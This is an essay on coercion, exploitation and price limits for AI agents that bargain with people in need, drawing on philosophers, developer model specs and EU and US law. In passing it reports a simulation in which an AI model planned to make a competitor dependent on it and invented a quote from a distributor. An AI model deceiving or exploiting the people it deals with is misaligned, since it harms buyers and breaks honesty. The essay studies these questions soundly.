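We can turn the philosophers' accounts into four rules. A prevention rule, based on Zimmerman, forbids offers to people whom the agent has kept from a better alternative. A need rule, based on Feinberg, forbids offers to people who would suffer an unacceptable loss if they refused. A third rule, based on Wertheimer's definition of coercion, forbids threats to withhold what the agent owes, and a fourth, based on his account of exploitation, forbids unfair terms.

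| Case | Prevention rule | Need rule | Wertheimer's coercion rule | Fair-terms rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys up the medicine | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if the agent owes the patient a dose | Forbids |
| Has the last stock by luck | Allows | Forbids | Forbids if the agent owes the patient a dose | Forbids |
| Could save the hiker for $2 | Allows | Forbids | Forbids if the agent owes an easy rescue | Forbids |
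| Offers $1 million for the diet | Allows | Forbids | Allows, unless the agent already owes the person help | Allows |
| Won't sell the filter | Forbids, if the agent would normally have sold it | Forbids the water sales, not the refusal | Allows, unless the agent owes the village a filter | Allows, but the water must be fairly priced |

"Allows" means only that the rule doesn't forbid something. Zimmerman thought a lucky monopolist could exploit a patient, so he would not have approved of the $50,000 price after the fire.

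### What the agent did before the offer

The prevention rule is narrow, and auditors can use records to check whether an agent followed it. A purchase ledger shows whether the agent bought up the medicine, so nobody has to decide what a dose is worth or how desperate the patient was. AI agents may also leave fuller records than human traders do. In Andon Labs' simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 wrote down its plan to make a competitor dependent on it.

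Zimmerman holds that a monopolist who received the whole stock as a gift exploits the buyer but does not coerce them, which leaves a gap in the rule. If the company bought up the medicine and then gave it to the agent, the agent itself would not have prevented any alternative. The rule must therefore also cover what the principal did. Ten agents could also each buy a tenth of the stock and ask the same high price. Zimmerman allows that someone may prevent an alternative with the help of others, but no single agent's ledger would show this.

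The refusal to sell a filter is harder to judge. Zimmerman counts a refusal to sell as prevention if the owner would have sold in the normal course of events. This agent sells filters to everyone else, so its refusal counts. But a new agent has no history, and its developer and principal decide what it will normally do. If the company tells it from the start never to sell filters to its water customers, refusing them is normal, so the refusal would not count. It might be better to ask whether the agent would have sold the village a filter if the village had not been buying its water.

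Zimmerman also wrote in 1983 that coercion generally involves exploitation, though he wasn't sure whether an offer must be exploitative to be coercive. If it must, an agent that bought up the medicine and still charged $100 would not be coercing anyone, and auditors would need a standard of fair pricing after all. A simple ban on buying up essential goods would avoid this problem, but it would be stricter than Zimmerman's account.

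The main objection to the prevention rule is that it allows the $50,000 price after the fire. Zimmerman mentions that the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen used a weaker idea of prevention, one that includes stopping people from taking what you have. By that standard, the agent does prevent the patient from getting the medicine, but any pharmacy that locks its shelves also prevents people from getting medicine.

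This gap matters more as an agent's resources grow. A trader with modest means has to corner a market before charging monopoly prices, but a company that already runs the only drones or the only water plant in a region may never have to block anyone's alternatives, because none exist.

### What the buyer needs

The need rule forbids the $50,000 price regardless of how the agent got the medicine. The rule depends on the patient's situation, which is the same whether the other doses burned or the agent bought them. It also identifies the people competition does not protect.

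Unfortunately, this rule forbids much more than harsh prices. The destitute person can't afford to refuse $1 million, so it rules out that offer too. Read strictly, it even rules out selling the dose for $100, since the patient would die without it at any price. An agent could obey by giving the medicine away, but also by not dealing with desperate people at all.

The medieval worry about lending at interest was similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas was particularly concerned that people often borrow out of necessity and so do not fully consent to the loan. That is a reasonable concern about lenders, but if the only person willing to lend the farmer $500 is forbidden to charge interest, the farmer may get no loan and lose the farm.

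Feinberg and Garnett didn't propose such a ban. Feinberg thought a coercive offer could increase someone's freedom, and Garnett thought the money could far outweigh the badness of serving another person's purposes. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, even Wertheimer accepted that we may call an inducement coercive when it is so large that refusing it would be irrational. His example is a synagogue that charges non-members so much more for tuition that joining saves money. This use of the word is natural, but it's a poor reason to stop an agent from offering a destitute person $1 million.

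The need rule does identify a problem that a fair price does not solve. A company offering to pay one person to follow a test diet for a year is not very worrying. If its agent made similar offers to ten million destitute people, a large population would be living by rules that the company chose for its own purposes. Garnett suggested that people may have a right not to be too completely subject to someone else's will, and an agent that can bargain with millions of people could violate such a right even if it paid them all well.

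Need is therefore a better reason for examining an offer closely than for forbidding it.

### What the agent asks for

A fair-terms rule regulates the price directly. It forbids charging $50,000 for the medicine or the water, but allows the $1 million offer if that is fair pay for a year on the diet. It also leaves the agent a reason to deal with desperate people, since the agent can still cover its costs and make a reasonable profit.

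The difficulty is deciding what is fair. Zimmerman suggests, roughly, that a seller exploits a buyer only if the seller gets much more than the lowest price they would accept and the buyer gains hardly anything. Like an equal division of the surplus, this test depends on how much the buyer can pay, so the agent could charge $50,000 for the dose without exploiting a patient who has $5 million.

The usual price is a more practical standard for the medicine. Before the fire a dose cost $100, and the agent's own costs have not changed. If replacing the stock now cost $300, the agent could show the invoice. The usual price is less helpful for the diet, because hardly anyone sells a year of their meals.

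The rule also needs a limit on when it applies. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Will Kymlicka, an employer exploits someone who works for extra spending money, even though the government guarantees everyone enough to live on. If fairness were the only test, the agent would have to justify its price to every buyer, including people shopping for yachts. It would be more practical to use the need rule to set the limit, so that the agent has to justify its price only when the buyer has no acceptable alternative.

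Unlike the prevention rule, a rule about terms covers only the bargains an agent makes. It doesn't stop an agent from buying up the medicine and refusing to sell any, because that agent has offered nobody unfair terms. It also doesn't require the agent to sell the village a filter.

Limiting the agent to a fair price reduces its reason to refuse to sell the village a water filter. Suppose the village has 200 people, and clean water costs the agent $1 a person each day. If it charges $3, it makes $146,000 a year, all of which it would lose by selling one filter. If it may charge only a fair price of $1.10, it makes $7,300 a year, so it gains much less by keeping the village dependent. Similarly, an agent that may charge only $100 for a dose has little to gain by buying up the supply.

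### An argument that the two sides converge

Wertheimer's definition of coercion seems at first to permit most harsh offers to desperate people, while Feinberg's counts them as coercive. For an agent with vast resources, however, the two may lead to the same verdict. The argument uses Wertheimer's definition but isn't his:

1. Anyone who can save a person from a severe loss at very little cost to themselves has a duty to do it.
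2. Because the agent has such vast resources, saving most of the desperate people it deals with would cost it very little.
3. The agent therefore owes most of these people a rescue, at least if they cover its costs.
4. On Wertheimer's account, it is coercive to threaten to withhold what you owe from someone who has no reasonable alternative.
5. The agent's harsh offers to these people are therefore coercive.

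A boat owner with $50,000 who spends $50 on fuel gives up 0.1% of what they have. The same share of the company's $10 billion would be $10 million, and the hiker needs a $2 bottle of water. If the boat owner has a duty to help, it is hard to see how the agent could object that helping costs too much. By asking for $50,000, the agent threatens to let the hiker die unless the hiker pays for help it already owes, like a lifeguard who demands payment to rescue a swimmer.

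Zimmerman would not accept the conclusion, because he kept duties out of his definition. But he noted in 1983 that the differences between his account, Cohen's and Feinberg's matter less if we ask whether circumstances, rather than another person, force someone to accept an offer. For example, all three could agree that the patient's circumstances after the fire leave no real choice.

The argument also has an awkward consequence for the $1 million offer. Suppose the agent owes the destitute person enough food to survive, because providing it would cost the agent almost nothing. If it will provide the food only if the person accepts the diet, it threatens to withhold what it owes, however well it pays. To avoid this, the agent would have to provide the food before making its offer. So if the argument works, Wertheimer's account becomes stricter about generous offers as well as harsh ones.

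### Whose resources, and whose duties

An agent that spends $50 of the company's $10 billion on a stranger is giving away someone else's money, unlike a passing boat owner who spends $50 of their own on fuel. If the money belongs to a pension fund for retired nurses, the nurses may object to the agent spending it this way.

The nurses have a much weaker objection to the agent saving a hiker for $2. Nobody would blame a shop assistant who used the shop's bandages on a bleeding customer without asking the owner. And if the hiker repays the $2, the nurses miss out only on a large profit, and people usually can't avoid a duty by pointing out how much they could earn by neglecting it.

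A more serious problem is that a skilled agent can act for a poor principal. A village pharmacy close to bankruptcy could use one of the world's most capable models. Its agent might bargain very well, but giving away ten doses could ruin the owner. The second step of the argument depends on the principal's resources, so it fails for this pharmacy, though the pharmacy can still sell at cost.

The encyclopedia discusses the nineteenth-century writer Thomas Hodgskin, who held that people have a natural right to what their own labour produces, and contrasted this with property rights that exist only because the state enforces them. By that standard, if an agent earns money with almost no human help, someone who owns it and does nothing else has a weak claim to its earnings. A demanding duty to help would therefore take less of what is naturally theirs. But most people's savings include rent,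 interest or gifts, and few of us think this gives strangers a stronger claim to those savings.

Small duties can also add up. If 200 million people each need $50, helping them all for free would use up the company's $10 billion. We could limit the duty to 10% of that money, which would pay for 20 million rescues. But then a harsh offer to the last person within the limit would be coercive and the same offer to the next person would not, even if they were equally desperate and asked for help a minute apart.

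A better answer, for people who can pay, is that the argument requires only a duty to help at cost. If 200 million people each pay $50 for a rescue that costs $50, the company has as much money as before. An agent that demands $50,000 for that rescue therefore can't explain its price by saying that it has already helped too many people. The difficulty remains for people who can't pay even $50. The agent could lend them the money, but some would never repay it, and those losses would add up.

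Scarcity limits the duty in a different way. If ten patients need the agent's last dose, the agent can't owe the dose to all of them. But if Berkey is right that the agent owes it to each patient to sell the dose to one of them on fair terms, it would still do wrong by auctioning the dose.

The remaining question is whether an agent has duties of its own or, as one view holds, only those it inherits from its principal. A company that would wrong a patient by demanding $50,000 through a human salesperson also wrongs them by making the same demand through software. In many cases, the company's duties are enough for the argument, so we don't need to decide whether an AI system can have moral duties.

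Giving an AI agent only its principal's duties works less well when the principal knows nothing about the emergency. Someone asleep at home has no duty to rescue a hiker they have never heard of, so nobody has a duty to drop water for the hiker, and the principal has a reason to stay uninformed. One solution is to treat the principal as knowing whatever the agent knows. Another is to give the duty to whoever is in control on the spot, as the Salvage Convention does when it requires a ship's master to help people in danger at sea.

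However, AI agents with their own duties to rescue strangers would be hard to control, because they would spend their principals' money whenever they judged that morality required it, and they might judge badly. Letting an agent refuse to demand $50,000 grants it much less power, because the agent gives nothing away and the principal can still decide whether to sell at a fair price.

The convergence argument is therefore strong when the rescue is easy, the principal is rich, and the person can cover the principal's costs. It is weaker when the principal is poor, the person can't pay, or only the agent knows about the danger. A developer who forbade only coercive offers would have to settle these questions before knowing what the agent could charge. The exploitation account is the better basis for rules about terms because it forbids the $50,000 price in the first three cases without requiring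 answers to these questions. A prevention rule should accompany it to cover agents that buy up supplies or keep people dependent. Whether the agent also coerced the person still matters after a deal is made, because on Wertheimer's account a coerced promise does not bind.

### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 2026 version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. In a sale, these people presumably include the buyer.

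These values point towards different accounts, and none of them is a rule about price. Minimising harm means considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Buying up a medicine foreseeably leaves patients worse off, so this value resembles the prevention rule. But if an agent still has medicine after a fire, selling it to a patient helps them more than not selling it, even at $50,000. Care is closer to the fair-terms rule, since a decent pharmacist would not charge that much. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, so it gives an agent a good reason to sell the village a filter.

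How much weight a buyer gets may depend on how the company sets up the sale. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the developer who builds an application, and the developer's above the user's. Its examples of users include people who use a shop's customer service chatbot. A patient with the same need for medicine may therefore be a user when typing to the company's sales agent, but an outsider whose messages carry no authority when bargaining by email or through their own agent.

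The 2025 version also justifies giving developers so much freedom on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. That is reasonable for most apps, but a patient whose only supplier is this company can't switch to a competitor. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

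Mowshowitz also points out that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Under a new rule that users can't override, models must treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. This would be useful in tests like Vending-Bench. But Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. A patient's loss of $50,000 is the direct result of the sale, so on a literal reading the rule doesn't cover it.

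OpenAI does not want its models to take on a general duty to help strangers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's reason is that it would otherwise have to judge what is good for society every time it taught a model which instructions to obey. This is a good argument against agents giving away their principals' money. It is a less persuasive argument against limiting what agents charge, because OpenAI already sets other limits that developers can't override.

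Anthropic's rules for its Claude models address negotiation more explicitly. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties whose interests it should still weigh. They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. *Claude’s Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a related instruction to be courteous to AI agents that are not Claude's principals.

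The requirement to be honest would rule out Fable 5's invented quote from another distributor. The requirement to be considerate is vaguer. It could mean that Claude should not charge a dying patient $50,000, or only that it should be polite when it does. The constitution ranks being ethical above being helpful to a principal, which supports the more demanding reading. Of these accounts, the exploitation account fits the wording best, because it allows an agent to seek a good deal for its principal but not to take unfair advantage. But the wording does not define unfair advantage, and was probably not written with any of these theories in mind. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that puts less emphasis on Claude's ethical theorising than on its knowing how to act ethically in a particular situation.

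Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they think clear rules make more sense in some circumstances, including when mistakes would do severe harm, when an individual's judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Bargains with desperate people fit this description well. Someone offered a bad price can lose their home or their life, and a principal who stands to make $49,900 on a dose has a strong reason to talk the agent into charging that much more than the dose cost.

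## Limits on the terms AI agents may propose to people in need

Developers can rewrite the rules they give their models, and a principal who dislikes one developer's rules can use another developer's model. Laws are harder to avoid, and a few already limit what AI agents may do to vulnerable people. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, comes closest to banning the exploitation of desperate people.

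### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divides the ban into four conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability that a person has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
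- The objective or effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if all four conditions hold and there is a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the harm. It covers both the developer that supplies an agent and the company that uses it.

The list of vulnerabilities covers poverty better than desperation. The European Commission includes people in extreme poverty, and sometimes people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt. One of its examples is an algorithm that aims ads for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. But a well-off person who is drowning or has a sudden infection belongs to none of the listed groups. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, but only against subliminal, manipulative or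 deceptive techniques, and an agent that openly asks $50,000 for a dose of medicine uses none of these.

It is also unclear whether a high price distorts anyone's behaviour. A patient who pays $50,000 would have bought the same dose for $100, so one could argue that the agent changed only the price. But the Commission thinks vulnerability can force people into behaviour "against which they cannot protect themselves", which seems to describe this patient. The ban doesn't require the company to intend the distortion. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it also doesn't require that the buyer's ability to make an informed decision be impaired, so it can protect someone who is thinking clearly.

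Whether the buyer suffers significant harm depends on the baseline. Paying $50,000 is no harm compared with dying. But the Commission's examples of harm include insurers that use AI to charge low-income people more for the same cover. These customers may still be better off insured than uninsured, so the Commission seems to be comparing their price with what other people pay.

A regulator might still hesitate to use the ban against a harsh price. The Commission wants a narrow reading because the fines are the highest in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are also non-binding, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Anyone affected can complain to a regulator, but other laws determine whether a buyer gets any money back.

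The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 without changing Article 5(1)(b). It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Laws on prices

In November 2026 the Commission proposed a rule that deals with prices more directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 13 would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Vulnerability would include any misfortune grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, so the rule would help a patient who panics more than one who stays calm, though both need the medicine equally. Traders would not have to collect extra data to identify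 vulnerable consumers, so the ban might not apply to an agent that never asks about a consumer's circumstances.

Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that the proposal also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open how well it would protect consumers who deal with such agents.

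American lawmakers have concentrated on the data that sellers use to set prices. In April 2026 Maryland became the first state to ban grocers from using personal data to raise a customer's prices, The Washington Times (2026) reported. New Jersey followed in July with a grocery law that mostly takes effect in August 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the law, adds that consumers can sue under it. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in June, The Jersey Vindicator reported.

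New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) reports that it would stop companies from setting prices with data they could trace to a person, such as income, browsing history or location. Discounts for groups such as teachers and pensioners would remain legal. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in late July. The New York City Council has since approved its own ban, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

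Laws like these can stop an agent from singling out one desperate buyer for a high price, but not from charging everyone a high price when all its customers are desperate.

Price-gouging laws limit the price itself. Section 396 of California's Penal Code, for example, generally forbids sellers to raise the price of food, medical supplies and other essentials by more than 10% after officials declare an emergency, unless the sellers' own costs have gone up. This limit applies whatever the seller knows about the buyer, but only after a declared emergency, so one patient's need for a dose tonight would not trigger it.

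### Who answers for an agent's bargain

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has written a model law, which states may choose to adopt, on contracts that automated systems make. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever the system does counts as an act of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. A company also can't excuse breaking a law by saying that it used an automated system.

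The model law deals practically with a principal who is asleep when the agent makes a harsh demand, by holding the principal responsible anyway. But it has no rule about fair terms, and its rule on responsibility can also hurt the weaker side. If a patient's own agent is supposed to spend at most $100 but agrees to pay $80,000, the agreement counts as the patient's. An optional article would release the patient if the patient could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this and the seller knew, or should have known, that. It would not release a patient who had told the agent to pay whatever was necessary.

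The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, has adopted principles for AI assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (European Law Institute, 2025) says they aim to provide a clear legal framework for such assistants. Slides by Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), who helped lead the project, list twelve guiding principles for automated decisions in general, including traceability, reasons for decisions, and human review of significant decisions. Traceability would make overcharging easier to prove. Human review is less useful if the reviewer works for the seller, because it will catch an agent's mistakes but not a company's deliberate policy of charging as much as it can.

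The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for automated deals. The project, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, is due to end in March 2027. A limit on prices for people with no alternative could go into terms like these without waiting for new legislation.

### Limits on price

Suppose a medicine costs a company $20 to deliver and sells for $25 where several companies compete. A patient who can get it only from this company's agent would pay up to $80,000.

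| Rule | Price | Company's gain | Patient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 20% | $24 | $4 | $79,976 |
| Competitive price | $25 | $5 | $79,975 |
| Equal division of the surplus | $40,010 | $39,990 | $39,990 |
| No limit | $80,000 | $79,980 | $0 |

Limiting the price to cost plus 20% is simple, but it lets the company earn more by spending more. If delivery cost $200, the company could keep $40 instead of $4. It could also buy the medicine from its own subsidiary at an inflated price. The $24 limit may also be too low. If competing companies can't sell for less than $25, the $5 above the $20 cost probably pays for rent, unsold stock and other expenses that the $20 leaves out.

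Equal division would again tie the price to what each patient can afford, and New York's bill would forbid the agent from using data about a person's income to set prices.

The competitive price is the best starting point for a limit on what an agent may charge, because other companies' sales determine it and an auditor can look it up. The agent should be able to add the extra cost of supplying a particular patient. If the competitive price is $25 and reaching a remote village takes a $300 drone flight, the limit would be $325, and the company would have to keep the invoice. During a shortage, when desperation raises the market price, the limit could be the price before the shortage plus any increase in the company's costs.

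Alternatively, the agent could deliver the medicine immediately and let a third party set the price later, as courts and arbitrators do in salvage. This works well for unusual rescues whose cost nobody can predict. It makes less sense for an ordinary $25 dose, since a $500 hearing would cost 20 times as much as the medicine. Some patients would also never pay, and if one in five didn't, the award would have to be $31.25 to bring in an average of $25 a dose.

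A published scale of awards would make most hearings unnecessary, and a maximum stated in advance would reassure patients who might otherwise refuse help for fear of the bill. The third party would have to be independent of the company. This is hard to secure, because a company with thousands of disputes can send an arbitrator a lot of business, while each patient probably appears only once.

### Terms to bar at any price

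A limit on price offers little protection if the agent can ask for something other than money. A company worth $10 billion may care more about a person's labour, data or vote than about their savings. Some terms should therefore be off limits however much the agent offers in return.

Servitude is the clearest case for a limit. John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be free to give up their freedom, and courts generally refuse to force people to carry out a promise of personal service. The test diet from the previous section shows where the limit might lie. An agent may pay a destitute person $1 million to follow the diet for a year, as long as the person can stop at any time and keep the money earned so far. Without the right to stop, the company would control what someone eats for a year because of a decision they made when they had nothing.

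Irrevocable claims on future income are dangerous because their cost is easy to underestimate. For a patient who will earn $30,000 a year for 20 years, a 90% claim costs $540,000. Even a 1% claim costs $6,000, which is 240 times the medicine's competitive price of $25. But banning every claim on future income would hurt patients who have no cash today and could easily pay that price out of next month's wages. A better rule would allow such a claim only if it ends once the patient has paid the fair price, with reasonable interest.

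Selling political rights also affects people outside the deal. If the agent that supplies a village's water bought the votes of most adults, it could choose a council that would never build a public well, and the villagers who had refused to sell would be governed by that council too. The non-worseness claim can't justify such a deal, because it applies only to deals that harm nobody else.

An agent should also not be able to demand promises that keep people dependent on it, such as promises never to buy a water filter, deal with a competitor or complain to a regulator. The villagers might accept any of these for a small discount, and the agent could then raise its prices. The prevention rule covers what an agent does before it makes an offer, and a ban on such terms would extend the rule to what the agent asks for in the offer.

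These bans could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. A dying patient with no money might sensibly prefer servitude to death, and if the company would help on no other terms, the patient would die because of the ban. But the company would lose only $20 by giving the dose away, and it could instead lend the patient the price. If it would accept a lifetime of service but not a $25 debt, it can't claim that it needs the harsher term to cover its costs.

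### Why better procedures rarely help

Lawmakers often prefer rules about procedure, since these leave people free to make their own bargains. Such rules could require an agent to disclose its terms clearly, wait until the buyer has seen an independent adviser, or let the buyer cancel within two weeks.

None of this does much for the patient facing an $80,000 bill. The patient already understands the price, a good adviser would recommend paying it, and waiting for an appointment might be fatal. A right to cancel doesn't help if the patient has to give the medicine back, and they can't give it back once they have swallowed it. Letting the patient keep the medicine and cancel only the price would amount to a price limit.

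Procedures such as a right to cancel are more useful when there might be an alternative that the person hasn't found. Suppose a borrower takes $1,000 from an agent in return for $6,000 of future wages, and has two weeks to cancel by returning the money. Replacing this deal with an ordinary $1,000 loan that costs $1,100 to repay would save the borrower $4,900. The right to cancel is worth nothing if nobody else will lend, but if the borrower has a 30% chance of finding such a loan within the two weeks, it is worth 30% of that saving on average, or $1,470.

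The most useful disclosure is therefore the buyer's alternatives, rather than the terms of the offer. A rule could require an agent that can search every supplier in seconds to tell the buyer the usual price and name any cheaper seller who could deliver in time. If the agent found none, it would have a record that the buyer had no better alternative.

### Proof, remedies and bluffing

A patient recovering from a serious illness would struggle to prove in court that no other supplier could have helped, while the company has the agent's records and knows its own costs. The patient should therefore have to show only that the product was essential and cost far more than usual. The company would then have to prove either that the patient had a realistic alternative or that the price was fair. This resembles the rule in *Amadio*, which made the stronger party justify the bargain.

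The company should be treated as knowing whatever its agent could easily have discovered about the patient's situation. If it could escape responsibility by showing that its agent never asked, companies would design their agents not to ask.

If the price was unfair, a court could void the bargain or rewrite it. Voiding it would leave the company with nothing for a dose that cost it $20. That may be a suitable penalty for deliberate overcharging, but it is harsh on a company that made an honest mistake about its costs. Reducing the price to $25 is fairer in the individual case, but gives companies little reason to charge fairly. Suppose the agent asks every patient for $80,000, and nine in ten later get the price reduced to $25. The company still receives an average of about $8,020 a dose. If courts voided those bargains instead, the average would be $8,000.

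To remove the incentive, a regulator would have to add a fine. If a share q of overcharged patients get the price reduced to $25, the fine in each of their cases must be at least

$79,975 × (1 − q) / q

This comes to about $8,900 if nine in ten complain successfully and about $720,000 if only one in ten does. Patients who have died or are frightened don't complain, so the second figure may be closer to what regulators would need. Auditors could reduce the amount needed by checking the agent's records. If they found every overcharge, q would be 1, and refunding the patients would be enough.

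Rules that protect desperate people also give others a reason to pretend to be desperate. Suppose a seller's agent normally charges $40 for a medicine but must charge $25 to anyone with no alternative. A buyer who could shop elsewhere can save $15 by lying, and a personal AI agent could tell the same lie in thousands of negotiations. The seller's agent should therefore rely on facts it can check, such as whether another supplier has the medicine in stock and could deliver it in time, rather than on how desperate the buyer sounds.

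When an AI agent can't be sure whether a claim is true, it should charge the lower price. Believing a bluffer costs the company $15, while a desperate patient charged $80,000 loses $79,975. With these numbers, believing everyone is worthwhile even if only one claim in 5,000 is true.

A simpler solution is to charge everyone $25 for essential medicine whenever the company is the only seller. Nobody would then gain by bluffing, and the agent would not need to collect information about people's illnesses or finances.

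### Whether limits drive help away

The usual objection to price limits is that sellers will stay away. A company that already has the medicine still has reason to sell if the limit covers the extra cost of reaching a buyer, but such a limit may not persuade anyone to prepare for emergencies. Suppose a depot in a remote region costs $100,000 a year to run and supplies 500 emergency doses, each of which costs $20 before the depot is counted. The depot adds $200 per dose, so the company must charge $220 to break even. With a limit of $25, it would lose $97,500 a year, so it would not build the depot.

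The limit should therefore include the cost of being ready, as salvage awards do. A price of $225 would keep the depot open and still be less than 0.3% of what the patient would pay. Or a government could pay the $100,000 directly and keep the price at $25, which would also help patients who can't afford $225. Under either method, regulators may underestimate how often a depot will stand idle, and some companies will then decide not to open one. That risk justifies a more generous limit, perhaps $300 or $400, but not $80,000.

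The other objection is that people will take more risks if they know rescue is cheap. A traveller who expects to pay $80,000 for an emergency dose will probably pack a spare, while one who expects to pay $225 may not bother. If a spare costs $25 and the chance of needing the emergency dose is 1%, the expected cost of the emergency dose is $800 at the higher price and $2.25 at the lower one.

In this example, the traveller who doesn't pack a spare is being sensible. The $225 covers the full cost of the delivery, so nobody else pays for the traveller's choice. Spending $25 to avoid an expected cost of $2.25 would be a waste. The high price makes people spend too much on precautions. Travellers also have a strong reason to be careful at any price, because the drone might arrive too late.

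The objection is stronger when other people pay for the rescue. If a helicopter flight costs $20,000 and the traveller pays only $25, each traveller who runs a 1% risk of needing one costs taxpayers about $200 on average. A government could reasonably charge careless travellers the full $20,000, spread over several years if necessary. It could also require travellers to buy insurance before they set out, when they can still compare prices or stay at home.
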